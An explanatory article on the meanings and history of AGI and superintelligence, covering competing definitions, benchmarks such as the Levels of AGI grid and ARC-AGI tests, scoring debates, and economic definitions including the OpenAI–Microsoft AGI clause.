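# Artificial general intelligence and superintelligence: what they mean, why they are being built, and why they may be the most powerful technologies

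## What the terms mean and where they came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches human ability across most cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, planning, writing and learning a new subject. Artificial superintelligence (ASI, or simply superintelligence) is AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every domain. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on society rather than its abilities, and includes any AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

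A system could meet one of these definitions and miss another. Specialised programs, each good at a single job, might together transform an economy even though none of them was an AGI. An AGI that cost more to run than the workers it could replace might change very little for years. Human ability also varies widely, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind (now part of Google), distinguishes "minimal AGI" from "full AGI". According to The Decoder's article *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he uses the first term for a system that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI would also cover exceptional achievements, such as a new scientific theory or a symphony.

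### Narrow and general AI

A narrow AI system does one kind of task. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* puts Deep Blue in the same class as AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human scientist. *Stronger* (Craft, 2012), a thesis on the few researchers with wider aims, described all existing AI as narrow, including Apple's assistant Siri and IBM's quiz-playing Watson, and found nothing near "the all-purpose intelligence of even a human child".

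A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is general by comparison. The same model can translate a letter, explain a tax form, write a program and discuss a chess opening. Early models did most of this badly. A language model of 2020 could chat about the Sicilian Defence and then propose an illegal move, while a chess engine on an ordinary laptop would beat any grandmaster but could not discuss the game. A system's breadth is therefore separate from its level of skill. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* makes the same point by comparing a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first language models, which were general but "barely articulate". AGI combines great breadth with human-level skill, and superintelligence has the same breadth with much more skill.

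Breadth is the harder of the two to define. Ben Goertzel, who did most to spread the term AGI, concedes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general, since every system will be better at some problems than at others. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), a critique of the whole idea of AGI, lists eight notions of generality in machine learning. One is the variety of tasks a system can already do, and another is whether engineers could train it for any task they chose. DeepMind's AlphaZero shows how much these can differ. The same learning method mastered chess, shogi and Go from scratch, but each trained program could play only one of them.

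### How a frontier model works

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, the network receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word or part of one. The training program then adjusts each weight slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely. It repeats this over an enormous body of writing.

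The network learns grammar and facts without anyone programming them in, because they improve its predictions. It needs geography to continue "the capital of Mongolia is" and arithmetic to continue "17 times 6 is". Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that this is why training on one narrow task produced such broad systems. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains much wider abilities in the process. Musser points out that human brains do not seem to work this way, since people who lose the ability to speak or understand words through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess. The claim therefore depends on how language models are built, with no clean separation between their linguistic and reasoning abilities, and would not apply to minds in general.

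After this first stage, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, on ratings of its own answers, and on problems in fields such as mathematics and programming where a computer can check the result. Then they stop changing the weights and put the model to use. To answer a question, the model produces one token at a time, adding each to the text before producing the next. Many recent models write long working notes before they answer, and they tend to do better on hard problems when they can write more.

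Compute is the amount of calculation a task takes, which researchers often count in arithmetic operations. Training a model takes compute, and so does each later use of it. Effective compute adjusts the count for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same ability with half the operations, a training run of the old size that uses the new method counts as twice as much effective compute as before.

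An agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Software around the model, called a harness, gives it a goal and a list of tools. The model writes an action, such as a command to test some code. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the model's text, and the model writes the next action. This repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out.

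Anyone measuring an AI system's ability has to decide whether to count the tools and software around the model. In the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, including built-in tools, because outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They admit that this is awkward, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. The software that runs the model, called a harness, can make a large difference to the score. In September 2026 the testing organisation ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

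Frontier models also have jagged capabilities, meaning they are superhuman at some tasks and weak at others that people find easy. In 2024, chatbots that could write working programs miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Such gaps tend to close, but others appear. A single overall score would hide these weak spots, so Burnell and colleagues propose profiling each system across ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning, and comparing it with a sample of adults. Jaggedness also blurs the line between AGI and superintelligence, since a system may be far beyond people in most areas by the time it reaches the ordinary human level in its last weak one.

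### From Turing to Gubrud

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing asked whether machines can think, found the question too vague, and replaced it with a test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The test is based only on performance, as are most later definitions of AGI.

John McCarthy coined the name "artificial intelligence" five years later, in a proposal dated August 31, 1955 for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, according to Brooks's history of the field. McCarthy and three co-authors conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence", so the aim was general from the start. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the name a marketing term that grouped varied research problems together for a funder and set the group apart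 from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. Bender adds that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. The complaint is fair, since the label covers protein prediction, face matching and chatbots. The wish for a more exact word later helped produce "AGI".

Early researchers expected quick success. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. That did not happen, and funders lost patience. By the 1990s most of the field had turned to separate practical problems such as speech recognition. Many researchers avoided talk of human-level machines for fear of sounding like dreamers, and the original goal no longer had a respectable name.

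The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper written for a nanotechnology conference. Gubrud warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could each set off an arms race too fast for diplomacy to control. He defined advanced AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and are usable at almost every stage of industrial or military work "where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could "replace human brains" in tasks from running a mine to planning a battle.

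This definition already contains much of the later argument about AGI. One part compares the machine with the brain, and another concerns whether an employer or a general could do without people. When Burnell and colleagues quoted the definition in 2026, they left out the words "industrial or military", which makes it read more like a neutral measure of ability.

Gubrud also doubted that machine intelligence would stop at human level. Gubrud argued that a machine does not tire and its owner can copy it without "a 20-year educational process", and concluded that "merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability". This argument is about speed and numbers, and gives no reason to think that a million copies would have ideas beyond any human mind, which the stronger senses of superintelligence require. Gubrud also expected real systems to be only roughly human-like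 and to develop through varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence. This is a good description of jagged capabilities, written nearly thirty years early.

### How "AGI" spread

Few AI researchers seem to have noticed the paper, and the term was invented again. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative. He asked friends for something better, and Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date the suggestion to 2001, while Goertzel remembers "2002 or so". The editors rejected "strong AI", the inventor Ray Kurzweil's term, because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds, and because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed an unfair label for a system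 that played chess as well as Deep Blue. "General" also appealed because it recalled the g factor, the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

The book, published in 2007, described AGI differently from Gubrud, as systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones they did not know about when they were built. A slow, clumsy learner could meet this standard but not Gubrud's, because it would be no use in a factory. If a system could learn and do almost any job, but only under constant direction and with no understanding of itself, it could meet Gubrud's standard but not the book's.

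A small research community formed around the term, with a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 and a yearly conference from 2008. Its members were used to being outsiders. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s "people thought you were a nutcase" for even talking about real thinking machines. The community assumed that AGI would in time become superintelligence, because its members saw nothing special about the human level of intelligence.

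Legg brought the idea into industry. He wrote a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* in 2008 and co-founded DeepMind in 2010, according to 3M Health Information Systems' *AI Talk*. Using the term in public still took some nerve. At a San Francisco conference that August, Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis said he would talk about different approaches to building something, then hesitated before saying "AGI", according to a profile carried by SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers. OpenAI, founded in 2015, included the term in its 2018 Charter and linked it to economically valuable work.

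As the term spread, people used it more loosely. Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence or are asking whether a machine is conscious. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same about GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society, which organizes the old community's conference, noted that neither had named a definition or a test.

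### "Superintelligence" and the US government

The idea of superintelligence is older than the term AGI. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the current term with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) surveyed uses of the word in December 2026 and found that outside government it still usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities.

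At the end of September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the preferred federal term for AI of every kind in official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). He gave the White House science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Giella found that some agencies were still writing "AI" more than two months after the order. In US government documents from this period, "super intelligence" may therefore refer to ordinary AI, such as a chatbot.

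## Definitions that compare AI with human abilities

To decide whether an AI system matches human ability, a tester has to choose tasks, find people to compare it with, and combine the results. Researchers have made these choices very differently, so the same system can be close to AGI under one definition and far from it under another. Apart from a purely mathematical measure by Legg and Marcus Hutter, the main proposals all compare AI with people.

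### Levels of AGI

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems on a scale, as engineers already did with self-driving cars. Their "Levels of AGI" grid has rows for levels of performance and two columns that separate narrow systems from general ones. To count as general, a system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks and be able to learn new skills.

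| Level | Performance needed | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold |

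The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. Writing in English, for example, is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Each rating sets a minimum for most tasks, so a Competent AGI must at least match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks and may be far better at some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT and its rivals were Competent at short essays and simple programs but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy. They rated these chatbots Emerging AGI and listed no general system at any higher level.

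A system's level depends on what it can do, not on whether it thinks as people do, has a body, or is in use anywhere.

The 50th-percentile standard for Competent AGI is well above the level of an ordinary adult because it applies across many professions. No one person is a competent radiologist, tax lawyer, Hungarian translator and Python programmer, so a system at the median of each of those professions would have a range that nobody has.

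The grid doesn't specify which tasks to test or what share of them a system must pass. Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be very high but probably below 100%, because people are generally intelligent despite failing at some things. They would like a test to which examiners keep adding new tasks. Testers could then easily show that a system is not an AGI at a given level by finding things people can typically do and the system cannot. Proving that a system has reached that level is harder, and Morris and colleagues suggest accepting the claim once the remaining failures are too unusual to matter in practice.

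The two columns are also crude. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify such systems, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that generality comes in degrees and proposed five grades based on how many different tasks a system has mastered.

### Ten abilities and one score

Two years later, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplied the missing task list. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its tasks come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human abilities behind most modern IQ tests. Psychologists built that theory over about a century by giving many people many tests and working out which scores rise and fall together. People with large vocabularies, for example, also tend to know more facts, which suggests a shared underlying ability.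 The theory has general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow ones below those.

Hendrycks and colleagues score AI on ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total and divided into smaller parts. Reasoning, for instance, has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for understanding what other people know, and 1 each for planning and adaptation. In one reasoning question, a shopper picks up a closed can of mouldy crisps, and the AI must judge whether the shopper is likely to know about the mould.

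| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reverse a list after adding a number to it | 2 | 4 |
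| Long-term memory: storage | Recall a film from last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | List many uses for a pencil without inventing facts elsewhere | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Click or answer as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Mathematics, reasoning and hearing account for 19 of the 30 points that separate the two models. Both models are now old, and the website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists no scores for later ones.

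The "well-educated adult" in this definition is hypothetical, since Hendrycks and colleagues did not give their battery of tasks to a sample of adults. They concede that a score of 100% means mastery of everything on the list, which is more than a college degree implies. Anyone can give the tasks to a system and grade the answers by hand, so two graders may disagree. But a grader can also reword a question if a developer seems to have trained a model on it, which is impossible with a fixed test.

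Tests made for people can mislead when a machine takes them. A person who passes the bar exam can probably also read a contract and advise a client, because in people these abilities go together. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that a machine with the same score will not necessarily be able to do what that person could. Some psychologists doubt the theory even for people. Gary Lupyan of the University of Wisconsin–Madison thinks IQ tests reflect what a culture values at the time, and Alison Gopnik of Berkeley denies that general intelligence exists. Gopnik points out that abilities can work against each other, since the fast-changing minds that let young children learn quickly also make them plan badly. If Lupyan and Gopnik are right, the ten abilities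 can still be a useful checklist, but their sum does not measure any real quantity.

Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-5 a zero for memory storage, although language models can hold long documents in their context window, the text they can take in at one time, and can look up facts with a search tool. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" that hide a missing faculty. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, count only what a system can do, whatever the mechanism. The difference matters more now that agents keep notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that write the rules they have confirmed in files, which they can consult after the earlier text has dropped out of the context window. If such an agent can say what happened in last weekend's film, it is hard to see why it should score zero. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that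 workarounds are expensive and break down in tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. This is a claim about performance, which longer tasks would test.

### The trouble with averages

Suppose a system scores 90% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is (9 × 90 + 0) ÷ 10 = 81%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0% because one score is zero. The choice of formula therefore determines whether the system is rated as most of the way to AGI or as having made no progress towards it.

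The arithmetic mean treats abilities as interchangeable, so nine extra points in mathematics can make up for nine missing points in memory. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that this is wrong for general intelligence because abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, and learning is of little use to a system that retains nothing. Fourati would consider a system general only if it is adequate in every essential ability, a property he calls coherence.

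His measure uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*. Each average is found by raising every score to the power *p*, taking the ordinary mean of the results, and raising that mean to the power 1/*p*. At *p* = 1 this gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which falls even more steeply when one score is low. With *p* at minus infinity, only the lowest score counts. Fourati's final score is the mean of the averages for every *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 drops from 58% (Fourati's figure, one point above the published total) to 24%.

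The objection to plain averaging is sound, and Hendrycks and colleagues raise it themselves. They warn that a system could score 90% overall with nothing for memory storage and be functionally impaired by a kind of amnesia. The replacement, a geometric mean, also has faults. GPT-5 scores zero on one ability, so its geometric mean should be 0, but Fourati reports 16% because he replaces each zero with one millionth of full marks to keep the whole score from becoming zero. With the same substitution, the system in the example above would get about 23% instead of 0. A substitute of one thousandth would be no more or less justified but would double both figures, so the score depends partly on a number that has nothing to do with the model.

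The result also depends on how finely the tester divides the abilities. GPT-5 scores 60% on hearing, one of its better domains, but that score includes zeros for rhythm, musical judgment and telling speech sounds apart. When Fourati applies the geometric mean within the domain, the 60% falls to almost nothing. Fourati takes this to mean that even 24% is too generous. It could equally mean that the method is too strict, since with enough subdivisions everyone has a zero somewhere. A deaf person would score zero for hearing without being any less intelligent. A coherence measure first needs an argument about which abilities are essential, and that argument is much stronger for memory than for rhythm.

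Fourati's measure is more useful for showing where an improvement would matter. Increasing GPT-5's memory storage score from 0% to 30% would add only 3 points to its arithmetic mean but raise its geometric mean from 16% to about 55%.

### A profile in place of a score

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoid the problem in their 2026 framework by keeping the abilities separate. Eight of the framework's ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

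Testers give the system a varied set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be "held out", meaning that developers have never seen them and so cannot have trained a model on them, and an independent body should check both the tasks and the results. A large group of people then does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues want this group to represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a US high-school diploma. Finally, the testers produce a profile of the system, which gives the percentage of the group it outperforms in each of the ten faculties and the uncertainty in each figure.

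A system's rating depends heavily on which people it is compared with. A system with a beginner's knowledge of French would beat well over half of a representative sample of American adults, because most of them speak no French. It would rank near the bottom in the Levels of AGI grid, which would compare it only with French speakers. For the same reason, a system could look superhuman in specialist subjects under DeepMind's 2026 method and merely Emerging in the same subjects under its 2023 method.

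A profile can also set a higher standard than "human level" suggests. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the median in even one faculty has significant cognitive weaknesses. Most people would also have significant weaknesses by that rule. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all of them (ten halves multiplied together make 1/1,024). People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the true share is larger, but it must still be well below half. A system that matched a typical person in every respect, including that person's weak spots, would therefore not meet the standard.

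So far the framework is only a plan, and the profiles in the paper describe three imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are lacking for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. The framework covers creativity only through its component abilities. The ten faculties exclude response speed and propensities (what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do), although Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure both. No one has shown how a weakness in one faculty affects work in the real world, although a system that cannot plan would presumably struggle with long projects.

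### Intelligence as efficient learning

All of these methods measure skills a system already has. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, argued that this is the wrong thing to measure. A developer can obtain almost any particular skill with enough training data or enough hand-written rules, so the score reflects the developer's effort. If two students get the same mark in a Spanish exam, one after three months of study and the other after ten years, most people would call the first the better learner. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. By this definition, a system is an AGI if it can learn anything a person can, as efficiently as a person does.

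His first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of small puzzles on coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape. The puzzles require only basic notions, such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside, and no language or schooling. Each has a different rule, so memorising old answers should not help. The best entry in a 2020 contest solved about 20%, and the best in 2024 solved 53.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

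ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules. People need about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. In *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), Chollet, Knoop and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3, then one of the strongest reasoning models, scored 3%. By December, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Contest entrants have to work offline on limited hardware, but their winning score rose from 24% to 91% in a year, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

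These scores may partly reflect practice. Anyone can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train on the correct ones. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, believes that this has happened with the first two tests, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3, which used the ARC files' number code for colours in its reasoning, even though the prompt included neither that code nor the name of the test.

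### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions or stated goal and has to work out the controls and how to win by trial and error. To score each level, testers divide a typical human number of moves by the system's number and square the result. A model that needs twice as many moves as people gets 25% for that level. One that needs five times as many gets 4%, and the testers stop the run at that point. Later levels carry more weight, with the fifth counting five times as much as the first.

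ARC Prize says that people can solve all of the games, but it tested each game on ten members of the public and kept those that at least two of them finished. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median among only those who completed it. A randomly chosen person would therefore score below 100%.

No frontier model reached 1% at launch. The scoring rule exaggerates the gap somewhat, because it gives almost no credit for succeeding slowly, but the scores were low enough to show that the models were hardly getting past the introductory levels. Scores then rose very quickly.

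| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The November figures for Astra are again ARC Prize's, as quoted by Mowshowitz, and the one for Claude comes from his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The gap between the two columns has been disputed since July, when another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the official setup. That model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem in mathematics, so OpenAI looked for an explanation and found that the harness was discarding the model's reasoning after every move. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the fix, which was to keep the reasoning and summarise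 old material instead of cutting it off. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that only a setup without provider-specific settings allows a fair comparison between models.

A shared setup is better for comparing models with each other, but the adapted harness is better for comparing a model with people, because human players do not forget their reasoning after each move. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It has good reason to distrust harnesses that outsiders design around the games themselves. In early trials, one such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game but left it at 0% in another.

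ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a model learns how a game works, it generally needs about as many moves as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more, even after they could finish the games.

Whether that makes Astra an efficient learner depends on what one counts. The foundation considered data, time, computing and risk, and chose the number of moves to represent them all. Astra was far less efficient in money terms, since its run with the standard harness cost about $26,000, or about $475 for each of the 55 games, while human players received about $13 per game before bonuses. The count of moves also leaves out everything the model took in during training, which is the kind of prior experience Chollet's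 definition was meant to take into account. Developers usually keep their training data secret, so outside testers cannot include it.

### Tests as definitions

ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove that a system was an AGI, and it repeated this when Astra scored close to perfect. The benchmark's games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of life. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models and a co-author of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, agrees. He calls the result impressive but expects many failures in open-ended work. The definition has not changed in response to Astra's score, though it can look that way. It covers any skill a person can learn, and ARC-AGI-3 tests only a narrow range of those skills.

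A low score is not conclusive either. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% looked like a failure to learn, but changing two settings removed much of that apparent failure. A high score can also depend heavily on the people who prepared the system. Frieder's contest entry reached 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3 with an open model that he had compressed to fit on modest hardware, and he credits many separate engineering choices rather than any one advance. Both results provide some evidence about the model, but neither can be separated from the setup around it.

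For these reasons, a test works better as evidence that a system meets a definition of AGI than as the definition itself. Once developers know that a particular test stands for AGI, they have a strong incentive to prepare for it, and the score becomes a weaker measure of ability on other tasks. Withholding some questions from developers slows this down, as does adding new tasks. Morris and colleagues recommended adding tasks in 2023, and ARC Prize has in effect done so by replacing its test twice. The next replacement may have to drop the comparison with ordinary people, because few of them could provide a baseline for the abilities ARC Prize is considering how to test. These are open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

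## Definitions based on paid work and profit

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition is based on the work AI can do, which employers care about more than its memory or reasoning. It leaves out intelligence, learning and generality. Because "systems" is plural, a collection of specialised programs might meet the definition together.

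### What the Charter's words could mean

A coding agent that works alone for a day is autonomous in one sense, but a person still chose the job, wrote the instructions and checked the result. If those steps are part of the work, the agent did only part of it, and a "highly autonomous" system would also have to find out what the client wants and notice its own mistakes.

"Outperform humans" could mean doing better than the typical worker in an occupation or the best one. It is also unclear whether a system outperforms people if its work is only as good as theirs but much cheaper, though many buyers would choose it.

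Economists usually measure the value of work by what someone pays for it. This leaves out unpaid childcare and housework, and gives little weight to badly paid jobs that many people depend on. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to defining the goal by economic value at all, because doing so reduces scientific, engineering and social questions to a single financial measure.

OpenAI's definition doesn't exclude physical work. Nurses, cooks and builders do economically valuable work, so on a plain reading AGI would need capable robots as well as capable software. Many people assume that only work done on a computer counts, and the main tests of paid work cover only that kind. This makes the target much easier to reach, because "most" then refers to a smaller amount of work.

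### Most of what?

"Most" presumably means more than half, but half the tasks, half the jobs and half the wages are different amounts. Suppose an economy has ten workers who each divide the day equally among ten tasks.

| Occupation | Workers | Salary | Share of tasks AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | 3 | $40,000 | 100% |
| Shop assistant | 5 | $30,000 | 50% |
| Surgeon | 2 | $165,000 | 10% |

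AI can do 57 of the 100 tasks, so by that count it can do most of the work. It can do only three of the ten jobs, or 30%, from start to finish. Of the $600,000 that employers pay in wages, $228,000, or 38%, is for tasks that AI can do. If lawyers replaced the surgeons at the same salary, and AI could do 80% of the lawyers' tasks, the share of wages would rise to about 77%, but the share of whole jobs would still be 30%.

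A measure based on the economic value of work also shifts as prices and jobs change. Once AI can do a task, competition tends to push down its price, and the task then makes up less of the economy's value. If the price of every automated task in the first example fell by 90%, those tasks would be worth $22,800. The other tasks would still be worth $372,000, so the automated share would drop from 38% to about 6%, even though the AI could do as much as before. A tester can avoid this by fixing the list of jobs and their prices at a certain date, but OpenAI's definition doesn't specify a date. The date matters because jobs change over time. Most workers in 1800 farmed, so by that year's job list, machines took over most work long ago.

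The example assumes that people buy the same amount of everything after prices fall, which they often don't. Contracts on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, show some of what happens instead. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study of about 2.26 million of these contracts, from January 2021 to March 2026, by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA. In the kinds of work most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Education, job history and client ratings became less useful for predicting who would be hired, and the hourly rate became more useful.

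Spending can grow even as prices fall. On the same platform, the number of contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90% in the year to early 2026, while average pay per contract fell 13%, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). This implies that total spending rose about 65% (1.9 × 0.87 ≈ 1.65). OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, also found larger budgets and more hours in AI-related projects. A definition based on the value of work therefore depends on how buyers respond to AI as well as on what AI can do.

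### The Microsoft contract

The vague definition became a legal problem when OpenAI needed money for computing. In July 2019 it announced plans to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). For years, the companies' agreement provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it.

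In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 to consider AGI achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. That was the maximum total owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft.

This made some sense as a contract term, since it protected Microsoft's rights until OpenAI could pay its investors what it had promised them. But it works badly as a definition of AGI, because profits depend on rivals, prices and running costs as well as on ability. If five companies had equally capable systems and kept undercutting one another, perhaps none of them could earn $100 billion, while a company with a much narrower product and no competitors might.

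In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until the panel did so. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The panel would still have needed a definition precise enough to apply. In February 2026, the companies announced that the contractual definition "remains the same".

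Two months later they dropped the condition. Under the agreement of April 27, 2026, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, as does Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. Dates and payment caps are much easier to enforce than a claim about intelligence. OpenAI's president declared in September that AGI had arrived, but Microsoft's licence and OpenAI's payments no longer depended on whether he was right.

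### Tests built from paid work

Researchers have tried to measure economic ability directly. OpenAI's test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. The researchers chose the occupations with the highest total wages in each sector, provided that at least 60% of their tasks were digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task takes an expert about seven hours. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a price quote from a spreadsheet and international health standards.

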